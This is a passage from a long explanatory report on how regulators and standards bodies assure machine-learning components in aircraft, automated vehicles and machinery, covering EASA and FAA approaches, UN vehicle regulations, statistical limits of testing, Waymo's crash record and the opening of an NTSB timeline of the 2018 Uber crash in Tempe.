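6. Developers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers less precisely. A confidence of 0.801 could become 0.799 and fall below a threshold of 0.80.
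7. Testers measure performance again on the converted model.
8. Engineers install the constituent in its subsystem and test it against the requirements from the second step, then test the complete system.

The rest of the aircraft system follows an ordinary V-shaped development process at the same time. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour may depend on how several items work together, so testers cannot fully check the conversion on single items and have to confirm it after integration.

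Developers usually repeat parts of the process several times. If the fifth step shows that the network performs poorly in haze, they can collect more hazy images or narrow the design domain to visibility above five kilometres. EASA allows a constituent to have a narrower domain than its system, but the system then needs another way to guide the aircraft when visibility is between three and five kilometres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions of these domains as central to learning assurance.

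The limit on performance with new data is the hardest objective to meet. EASA's MLEAP project got inconclusive results for deep networks. EASA concedes that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. Its framework allows additional measures to address the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain a network.

### The system safety assessment

Engineers still analyse the whole system, beginning with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could fail and how severe the effects would be. They then set safety objectives, choose an architecture and assign an assurance level to each part. EASA keeps these steps and also asks how the machine-learning constituent can fail, where its uncertainty comes from, and what happens when its input lies outside its domain.

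For input outside the domain, EASA expects some combination of a monitor that detects the unfamiliar input, other functions in the constituent that can take over from the model, and a wider system that can keep the aircraft safe without the model. EASA accepts that monitoring is much harder when the input is an image than when it is a few numbers.

In the runway example, hardware failures already account for half of the permitted failure rate, which leaves one failure in 200,000 hours for everything else. The network misplaces the runway once in 10,000 hours, so a cross-check against GPS would have to catch at least 95% of those errors. Engineers can't calculate that percentage without knowing the network's error rate, or judge whether the error rate is acceptable until they have assessed the cross-check.

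The assessment continues after approval. EASA wants the system to record data in service, so that the manufacturer can detect declining performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. EASA (2026) suggests, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, asking every applicant how the evidence about an AI system connects with its safety assessment.

### The limits set in 2024

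EASA's 2024 paper limits how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only constituents with no items at design assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA set these limits because it has little experience of such systems in operation and because nobody has yet worked out an acceptable way to show compliance with some objectives at the highest levels.

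The table uses the maximum failure probabilities in European guidance for large aeroplanes, which differ greatly between levels. The last column shows the hours of failure-free operation needed to demonstrate each rate directly with 95% confidence.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
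| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

A manufacturer could collect 3,000 hours with a few test aircraft, and perhaps 300,000 with recorded flights and simulation, but nobody could collect 30 million before approval. The case for conventional software at levels A and B therefore depends almost entirely on the development method, and authorities do not yet trust any method for developing neural networks enough to rely on it to that extent.

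EASA's second limit forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a constituent. If the constituent is at level C, every item in it must be at level C. If its developers add a second network that cross-checks the first, they may not argue that each network now needs only level D because the other would catch its errors.

ISO 26262 lets carmakers develop two independent channels to ASIL B instead of one to ASIL D. Aviation has a similar practice for conventional systems, so developers would expect the same relief for learned components, but EASA is withholding it. EASA cites a lack of experience, but another argument for the rule is that redundant networks can make the same mistakes. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on different images, the networks' errors still had a correlation of about 0.6, so neither network was a dependable check on the other.

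The contrast with cars is smaller than it first appears, because redundancy can also reduce what is required of a constituent in an aircraft, though the redundancy has to come from the architecture around the constituent. EASA allows constituents in one system to have different levels, and engineers can use the ordinary aviation standard to assign those levels. A conventional backup outside the constituent might therefore lower the level that the constituent needs.

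### The proposed European rules

The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA has been applying its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 to replace these conditions with general rules. EASA designed the proposal to bring the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

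The proposal is not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. The AI Act does not require EASA to finish quickly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's duties for AI safety components in products now start on 2 August 2028, and that for civil aviation the Act relies mainly on the industry's own rules.

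EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds Level 3, in which the human may supervise from a distance or be absent.

EASA's announcements of the two proposals do not mention the limit on levels A and B or the ban on reductions inside a constituent, so they do not show whether EASA has kept either. The limit on levels A and B may well last for some time because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the international committee writing the matching industry standard had not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels.

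### The joint standard

That committee, which SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed in 2019, is writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Like DO-178C for ordinary software, it is meant to be a single document for machine learning that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept. It uses the same constituent and W-shaped process as EASA's guidance.

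SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the standard's seventh draft, says the first edition covers only supervised learning, only models that do not change after training, and only levels up to C. Developers must still carry out the functional hazard assessment, and they may not use the standard if the assessment calls for a higher level. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, the draft allows assurance level 3 and software assurance level 2, each one level more demanding than EASA allowed in 2024.

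The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. It also defines safety in terms of performance thresholds and accepted error, so a model can make some errors and still be correct. A runway network that misses one image in 1,000 is correct if its requirement permits that rate, but incorrect if the requirement permits only one in 10,000. Whether the model is correct therefore depends on a requirement that engineers derive from the system.

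The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the new date. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA was already worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules.

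### The FAA's objection

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers produce a model and too little on the model that runs on the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of a trained model, then show that the deployed system meets them.

A well-run process provides good evidence about ordinary code, because a reviewer can trace the code to its requirements, but training records are much weaker evidence of what a network will do. Two teams could follow the same W-shaped process and keep equally good records, yet one network might miss a runway in one image in 1,000 and the other in one in 100, a difference that only measurement would reveal.

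However, judging whether a measurement is reliable also requires evidence about the development process. Suppose two networks each miss one image in 1,000 in testing, but one was tested on images from the same flights as its training images. That network's measured error rate is probably too low, and only the data records would reveal the problem. EASA's guidance and the draft standard also require performance tests, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. The FAA is right that a completed process should not replace a measured result.

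The FAA is also working in a different order from EASA, which wrote general guidance first and is now applying it to products. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, the FAA starts with individual projects and leaves broader standards until later. It proposes beginning with low-criticality functions and "learned" models, whose weights stay fixed in service, before considering "learning" models, which continue to adapt.

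### A cruise-level adviser

The first project to go through this approach in detail was a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, developed by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel. Collins and the FAA chose the function because it is at level D.

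Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then used the agency's issue paper process, which settles how an applicant can show compliance when existing rules do not fit. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out the agreed method for this network, and the method applies to several FAA equipment standards. The approval concerned how to show compliance, so it is not evidence of how well the adviser performs in service.

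Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, stress that the FAA held the network to the full requirements of level D even though it was only part of a larger program. But those requirements are light, and Dmitriev and colleagues had already shown that a network can meet DO-178C at this level.

An adviser of this kind is also unusually easy to test. Suppose its inputs are the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind. The table applies the FAA's six properties to this adviser, with invented examples of evidence.

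| Property | What it means | Possible evidence for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected output in the development data | The network's altitude is within 500 feet of the algorithm's in 99% of cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its domain | Tests at permitted weights, and above the maximum weight |
| Expected error | Size of the error in use | Average difference on flights not used in training |
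| Level of confidence | Statistical support for the result | 95% confidence that at most one recommendation in 1,000 is badly wrong |
| Sensitivity | Effect of a small change in the input | Change in altitude when the wind changes by five knots |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | Examples for every range of weight, temperature and wind |

If engineers divide each input into 100 values, there are a million combinations, and the original algorithm can calculate the right answer for each. Even at one second per calculation, a single processor would finish in less than 12 days. The engineers could then check the network against the complete table. As with ACAS Xu, the network imitates something that already exists, so the team has a specification to test against. The Collins project shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a network, but it doesn't show what evidence the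 FAA would accept for a network that processes camera images.

### The traffic detector

PilotEye, a camera-based product from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne, has been in certification for much longer. It uses a neural network to find other aircraft and warn the pilot. In Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, its developers say it can detect drones, gliders and aircraft that carry no transponder, the radio device that many collision warnings depend on. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gives its assurance level as C, the highest that EASA accepts for a neural network.

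Detecting another aircraft with a camera is much harder to specify than choosing a cruising altitude. Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each are about 24 seconds apart at a distance of three kilometres. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels, an aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels wide at that distance. The network has to distinguish it from clouds, hills and dirt on the lens, and no existing algorithm can supply the right answer for every possible image. The distance at which the network must succeed depends on how quickly the pilot can react and turn, so setting it requires an analysis of the whole system.

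Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of PilotEye in December 2021, and EASA was due to validate the approval at the same time. The expected approval date then slipped repeatedly. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) gave a target of 2023, and *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) gave early 2025. By June 2025, according to AIN, the authorities had completed two of their four audits and the developers expected approval by the end of the year. In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) said PilotEye was still undergoing certification.

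Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise wrote that EASA's first formal approvals of AI applications were expected at the end of 2025. There appears to be no public report that either authority has approved PilotEye since.

The missed dates show how uncertain the route is for a company that has to pay its engineers in the meantime. They do not prove that the authorities were too slow, since companies tend to be optimistic about a first product and the system itself may have needed more work.

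### What caution costs

Delaying a product that would have prevented accidents allows those accidents to happen. Suppose a pilot misses 30% of the aircraft on a collision course, and a camera system misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 6%. Pilots who come to rely on the warnings might look out less, but even if they then missed 60%, the combined figure would be 12%, less than half the 30% they miss while waiting for the system.

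The conventional safety assessment gives little weight to this benefit because it focuses on what happens when a system fails. EASA may be changing that. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, describes a "net safety benefit" rule. An AI system that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one, unless its failure would be catastrophic. If the account is accurate, the grounds for this reduction would differ from those EASA rejected in 2024. The developer would have to show a benefit to the whole operation, and redundancy inside the constituent would still not justify a reduction.

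Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA require different evidence, manufacturers will have to certify the same product twice, which could make some safety improvements too costly to sell. They recommend that the two agencies run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU agreement.

Starting with low-criticality functions is sensible, but it will not automatically lead to approval at levels A and B. Millions of safe hours with a cruise-level adviser would show little about a network that looks for runways. The early projects are more useful for learning which kinds of evidence correctly predicted performance in service, which requires authorities to compare the predictions with operating records.

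The benefit argument also depends on evidence about the component. If the camera system in the example actually missed 50% of aircraft, and pilots relaxed until they missed 60%, together they would miss 30% if their misses were independent, the same as a pilot without the system. If they tended to miss the same aircraft, such as those in front of a low sun, they would miss more than a pilot without the system. The authorities can't tell whether the system makes flying safer or more dangerous without a trustworthy figure for how often it misses aircraft.

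## What do approvals of whole vehicles and machines rest on, and how much can testing prove?

Authorities that approve automated road vehicles look mainly at the manufacturer's organisation, its safety argument and the behaviour of the complete vehicle. They ask much less about the trained network than EASA or the FAA does. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The authority, or a testing company acting for it, examines the type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

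### Type approval in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, such as a shuttle on a fixed route. The authority examines several kinds of evidence:

- Safety concept: the manufacturer documents its hazard analysis, design and test results. Assessors make spot checks to establish whether the argument is logical and whether the vehicle's functions implement it.
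- Safety management: auditors check the manufacturer's processes for design, testing, suppliers and incidents. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.
- Physical tests: testers try selected functions on a track, simulate faults in individual units and observe the vehicle in real traffic.
- Monitoring in service: the manufacturer collects data from vehicles on the road and reports safety-relevant incidents.

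Some driving requirements are numerical. If a pedestrian steps into the lane, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the maximum braking, *ρ* the delay before braking starts and *τ* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a shuttle with belted passengers, the Commission assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared and times of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. At 60 km/h this gives 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which puts the pedestrian about 27 metres ahead.

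The rule applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane. A camera taking 20 frames a second would capture about 14 in that time. If the detector missed the pedestrian in all of them and in the next few, the vehicle would brake too late. So although the rule applies to the vehicle, it also limits the errors a network may make.

The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A shuttle with a good overall record would still fail if it hit cyclists at junctions more often than human drivers do. The scenario requirement partly answers Koopman's objection to relying on overall risk. The Commission suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may justify a different measure.

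In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of self-parking vehicle. The manufacturer specifies the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the vehicle can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or near the foot of a ramp, and the vehicle must stop for it.

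Eight successful runs provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if they were a random sample of parking manoeuvres, a vehicle that failed 31% of the time would still pass all eight about one time in 20. The test can reveal that a vehicle never detects a child behind a curve, but eight runs are too few to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000.

### UN Regulations 157 and 185

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane on motorway-type roads. The driver may look away but must take over on request. An amendment later raised the maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Approval combines an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documentation with track and road tests.

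A new UN regulation, No. 185, covers any system that performs the whole driving task within a defined operational design domain. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has almost the same technical content but a different legal effect. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to adopt it.

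The UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for both in June 2026. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

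The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this with a safety management system, a safety case, and a combination of simulation, track tests and road tests. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle rule-making tracker GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces a session report in which a co-chair of the drafting group said the group relied more on management systems, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests.

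Under a proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it compares its system with a human driver, and no method would count as better than the others. One company could compare crash rates while another compared reaction times in selected scenarios. An authority would have to judge each argument on its merits, much as assessors do under ISO/PAS 8800.

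The authority's own tests mainly check whether the manufacturer's results can be believed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International proposed stating explicitly that confirmatory tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing. If ten repeated track tests match the manufacturer's records, the results of its other 10,000 tests become more believable, but that doesn't make them more relevant if the manufacturer chose the wrong scenarios.

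The text of Regulation No. 185 still needs work. In September 2026, British officials identified requirements with no matching assessment rule and assessment rules with no matching requirement, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The UN expects to adopt guidance on interpreting the regulation in March 2027.

### Whether any of these rules asks about the network

None of the published outlines of No. 185 includes a separate requirement for evidence about a neural network, and neither does the European Commission's model assessment report. The report's headings cover the safety concept, the manufacturer's testing, the simulation tools and the results of physical tests, but not training data or a detector's miss rate. The Commission requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448, but names no AI standard.

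An assessor can still ask about the network, because the manufacturer has to explain how the vehicle handles failures to perceive its surroundings. The manufacturer can also include test results for its detector in the safety case. But whether the assessor sees them, and what counts as a good result, depends on the people involved in the approval.

A 2025 proposal for a UN working group on AI noted that approval authorities and their testing companies lack a frame of reference for auditing how developers produce AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). The problem also affects cars with a human driver, because existing UN regulations, including those on emergency braking, already require a functional safety assessment. In March 2026, Sweden's representative said authorities would eventually need clarity on how to assess AI.

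The Netherlands suggested in October 2026 that authorities audit an "AI management system" covering a manufacturer's data, model development, testing and changes. This approach would resemble the process side of EASA's learning assurance but would set no technical requirements for the model itself, so the FAA's objection to relying on process evidence would be stronger here.

Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the models' decisions or find the cause of a crash. The UN has left the question to a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a British paper on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, so that one approval could serve several carmakers. It warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility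 could become unclear.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. It can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lamps and airbags. They include no test of how well a computer drives, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a car without submitting evidence of how well it recognises pedestrians. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

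Adopting Global Technical Regulation No. 26 could change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start its own process to incorporate some or all of the regulation, and to notify the UN in writing if it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. The 15 possible chapters include the safety case and testing methods, but none is specifically about neural networks.

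Federal oversight thus depends heavily on information from vehicles already on the road. NHTSA has asked to extend its incident-reporting requirement for another three years, with fewer demands on companies. Incident reports help find faults, but they arrive after the public has been exposed to those faults.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 and originally drafted under Koopman's lead. It requires a safety case for the complete product, including its maintenance and its interactions with people, and lists topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. An assessor independent of the developers reviews the case. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any particular test.

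UL 4600's topics include machine learning, so a developer has to argue, for example, that its training data suit the intended conditions. The standard therefore covers the neural network in more detail than the European vehicle approval does, but it is voluntary, and developers that use it set their own thresholds.

UL 4600 also calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim in the safety case. Suppose one claim is that the camera misses a pedestrian in at most one approach in 10,000. The developer could count approaches in which the lidar detected a pedestrian and the camera did not. Twenty such approaches in 10,000 would disprove the claim, even if the car braked every time.

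Indicators of this kind can give warning before a crash. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested some of them on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to help engineers look for problems, but many close approaches end without a crash, so engineers cannot convert a count of them directly into a crash rate.

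### What a private certificate attests

Private companies also certify products, development processes and engineers' training. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A supplier's certificate may be useful to a carmaker, but it covers only the item and claims that the certification company examined.

Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) reports the first product certificate for ISO/PAS 8800. The chip-design company Synopsys received it in May 2026 after an evaluation by SGS TÜV Saar. The certified product is a hardware design for MACsec, a method of protecting data on a vehicle's internal network. It is not a system that drives the vehicle or perceives its surroundings, as the headline could suggest.

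Even a perfect detector would give the car wrong information if an attacker altered the camera images or the link delayed them by half a second. Synopsys says its design keeps the data intact and their timing predictable. The company supplies customers with an AI safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report.

A carmaker can use the certificate in the part of its safety case that deals with communication, but needs other evidence for the detector because the certificate provides no evidence about recognition. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 on a wet road will still miss one in 100 when the certified hardware delivers every image correctly.

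### Learned components in machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Makers of most machines will still assess their own products, but an outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If such a system is built into a machine, an outside body must assess that system but not the rest of the machine.

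A camera network that stops a press when a hand comes too close would clearly need the outside assessment if it kept learning in the factory. It is harder to say whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. A narrow reading would exempt most of the networks discussed so far, even though a fixed network can also miss a hand.

The regulation does require some information about the component when sensor data control a machine's safety-related operations. Where appropriate, the technical file must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how its makers developed and tested it. This comes closer to requiring model-level evidence than the vehicle rules do, but it doesn't specify a miss rate.

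ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives engineers a way to sort such cases. It classifies an AI system by its effect on safety, from making safety decisions to having no influence on them, and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology:

- Class I: existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover the technology, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to achieve them.
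- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A network that recognises hands would probably fall into Class II. TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, are drafting the ISO/IEC 22440 series to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples, but they have not yet finished any part of it.

Engineers can easily repeat the dangerous event when they test a machine, which they can't do for most cars. Suppose a press may fail to detect a hand at most once in every million times one enters the danger zone. An artificial hand that entered the zone every two seconds could complete three million trials in about 69 days, and three million trials without a miss would support the claim. The trials would have to include different gloves, sleeves, tools and lighting, because repeating one movement three million times mostly tests that movement.

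### How far a car must drive without a failure

The figure of three million comes from a general formula. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of driving *T* hours without one is e^(−*λT*). If the true rate were exactly at the permitted limit, a test with *λT* = 3 would end without a failure only about 5% of the time. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the test must therefore last

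*T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*.

The permitted rate can also be expressed per mile or per trial. The earlier figures for aircraft assurance levels and Mobileye's sensor channels use the same calculation.

| Permitted rate | Driving needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| One death in 10 million hours (the Commission's suggestion) | 30 million hours |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles (the US rate in RAND's 2016 study) | 275 million miles |

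The research organisation RAND pointed out that the last figure is impractical for a test before sale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years. The Commission's target is similarly impractical. The 1,500 shuttles that may be registered in a full year, each running 12 hours a day, would need more than four and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

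If one death occurs during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and if two occur, about 578 million. A safe car can also fail the test by chance. A car with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as required would fail about a quarter of the time.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so engineers can measure them sooner. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the rate RAND used, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a car could cause fewer injuries overall and still be worse in the rare, fast collisions that kill people, so using an injury rate to support a claim about deaths requires a separate argument about how the two are related.

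### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide system-level evidence on a scale that no manufacturer could collect before deployment. The company's researchers compared crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles.

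These differences are large, and chance does not explain them. However, the comparison depends on estimates of human crash rates, which are uncertain because people do not report every minor crash and Waymo's routes differ from average American driving. The researchers adjusted for both problems as far as the data allowed. Underreporting affects the result for serious crashes less, which makes that result especially useful, although it is based on far fewer events.

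Waymo's record was still short for judging deaths. At the rate in RAND's study, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 25% chance of causing none over that distance. Waymo's injury record was therefore much stronger evidence than its record on deaths. An average also combines many software versions and situations, and Waymo has had to recall vehicles for specific faults even while its overall crash rate was low.

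### Using evidence from before the test

The failure-free formula leaves out what engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include it by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as the car drives.

Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000 hours. Before the test, the engineers are 80% confident that the car meets it, and they consider lower failure rates steadily more plausible than higher ones. If an exponential curve describes their uncertainty, their earlier evidence is worth

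10,000 × ln 5 ≈ 16,100 hours

of driving without a failure. They need only about 13,900 more to reach 95% confidence, less than half of the original 30,000.

Another team might also start at 80%, but believe that the car either almost never fails or has a serious defect that causes a failure every 2,000 hours. This team would reach 95% after about 3,100 hours, because a defect that serious would probably have caused a failure by then. The two teams start with the same confidence but need very different amounts of testing, and the test itself cannot establish which team described the uncertainty correctly.

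Evidence about the parts can justify the starting confidence. For example, engineers might measure how often the detector misses pedestrians, prove that the monitor triggers the brakes in time, and test whether radar and camera fail together. None of these results gives the vehicle's failure rate, but together they can make a low rate plausible before the first test mile. However, if the engineers use recorded drives to set the starting confidence, they cannot count those hours again as part of the test.

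### Simulated driving

A simulator can produce millions of pedestrian encounters in a few days, including ones too dangerous to stage. Its results are evidence about the real car only to the extent that the simulated car fails in the same situations. The European Commission therefore requires manufacturers to compare simulated results with physical tests, and does not accept simulation in place of the physical tests set out in its regulation.

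Suppose the software completes 10 million simulated encounters without a collision. The formula gives an upper limit of three collisions in 10 million. Now suppose that one real encounter in 10,000 involves a reflection that the simulator does not reproduce, and that the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. Its real collision rate is one in 100,000, about 33 times the limit calculated from the simulation.

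The same limit on testing applies to comparing the simulator with reality. If engineers repeat 100 randomly chosen scenarios on a track and the results match the simulator's every time, they can be 95% confident only that simulator and track disagree in fewer than about 3% of such scenarios. A 3% disagreement rate may be acceptable for finding design mistakes, but it is far too high for showing that collisions occur less than once in a million encounters.

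In 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for qualifying simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November that it covers the simulator's performance, the process used to develop it, and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator that reproduces dry motorways well may still be unsuitable for tests involving pedestrians in heavy rain. The method can support evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, which helped to write it, hopes later versions will cover the latest simulation methods.

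### After an update or a move to a new city

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant throughout the test, but a software update can change it. Suppose a developer has a fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If it updates the software every 30 days and counts only the hours driven on the current version, it reaches the required 30,000 hours on the day it replaces that version.

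According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, a UN description of AI in vehicles also treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, followed by a controlled update, and earlier draft guidance advises against updates that significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. It is difficult to judge which changes are significant, because a small change in the weights can alter the output for one kind of pedestrian and leave the average score unchanged.

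The problem is greater when someone else controls the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses applications built on language models that suppliers may update without notice. The application's owner then cannot keep the approved configuration fixed. A carmaker usually decides when to release an update, so it at least knows when its old evidence needs review.

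Moving a car to a new city can have the same effect as changing its software. Suppose a car mishandles one tram in 1,000. In its original city it meets one tram every 1,000 hours, so it fails once in a million hours. In a city where it meets ten trams an hour, the same software fails once in 100 hours. The original record was accurate, but almost all of it came from streets without trams.

After a software change, developers can support the continued use of earlier evidence by replaying recorded drives with the old and new software, running both versions through the same simulated scenarios, and starting with a small number of supervised cars. For a new city, they can compare its roads, weather and traffic with those in the existing record and concentrate new tests on the differences. These steps are sensible, and discarding every earlier mile after a minor change would waste good evidence.

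The arguments are weaker when developers compare only totals. Suppose the old detector missed 1,000 pedestrians in a set of recorded images and the new one misses 800, an improvement of 20%. If both miss the same 500 people, the new detector finds 500 whom the old one missed but misses 300 whom the old one found. Perhaps those 300 are mostly people with umbrellas. The old fleet's safe miles are not evidence that the new detector will find them, because the old detector detected them. Engineers can identify this group before releasing the update by comparing the two networks' results image by image, whereas crash records would reveal it only after cars on the road had started failing to detect these people.

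## What have crashes and recalls shown about arguments made at system level?

A system-level argument relies on later stages and safeguards to compensate when one part of a vehicle makes a mistake. Crash investigations test that reasoning, because investigators can reconstruct what the car detected, what it predicted and why no safeguard prevented the collision. In several well-documented American cases, the car detected the hazard early enough to stop, but its software misjudged what would happen next or chose the wrong response.

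### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. The table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

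| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
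| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
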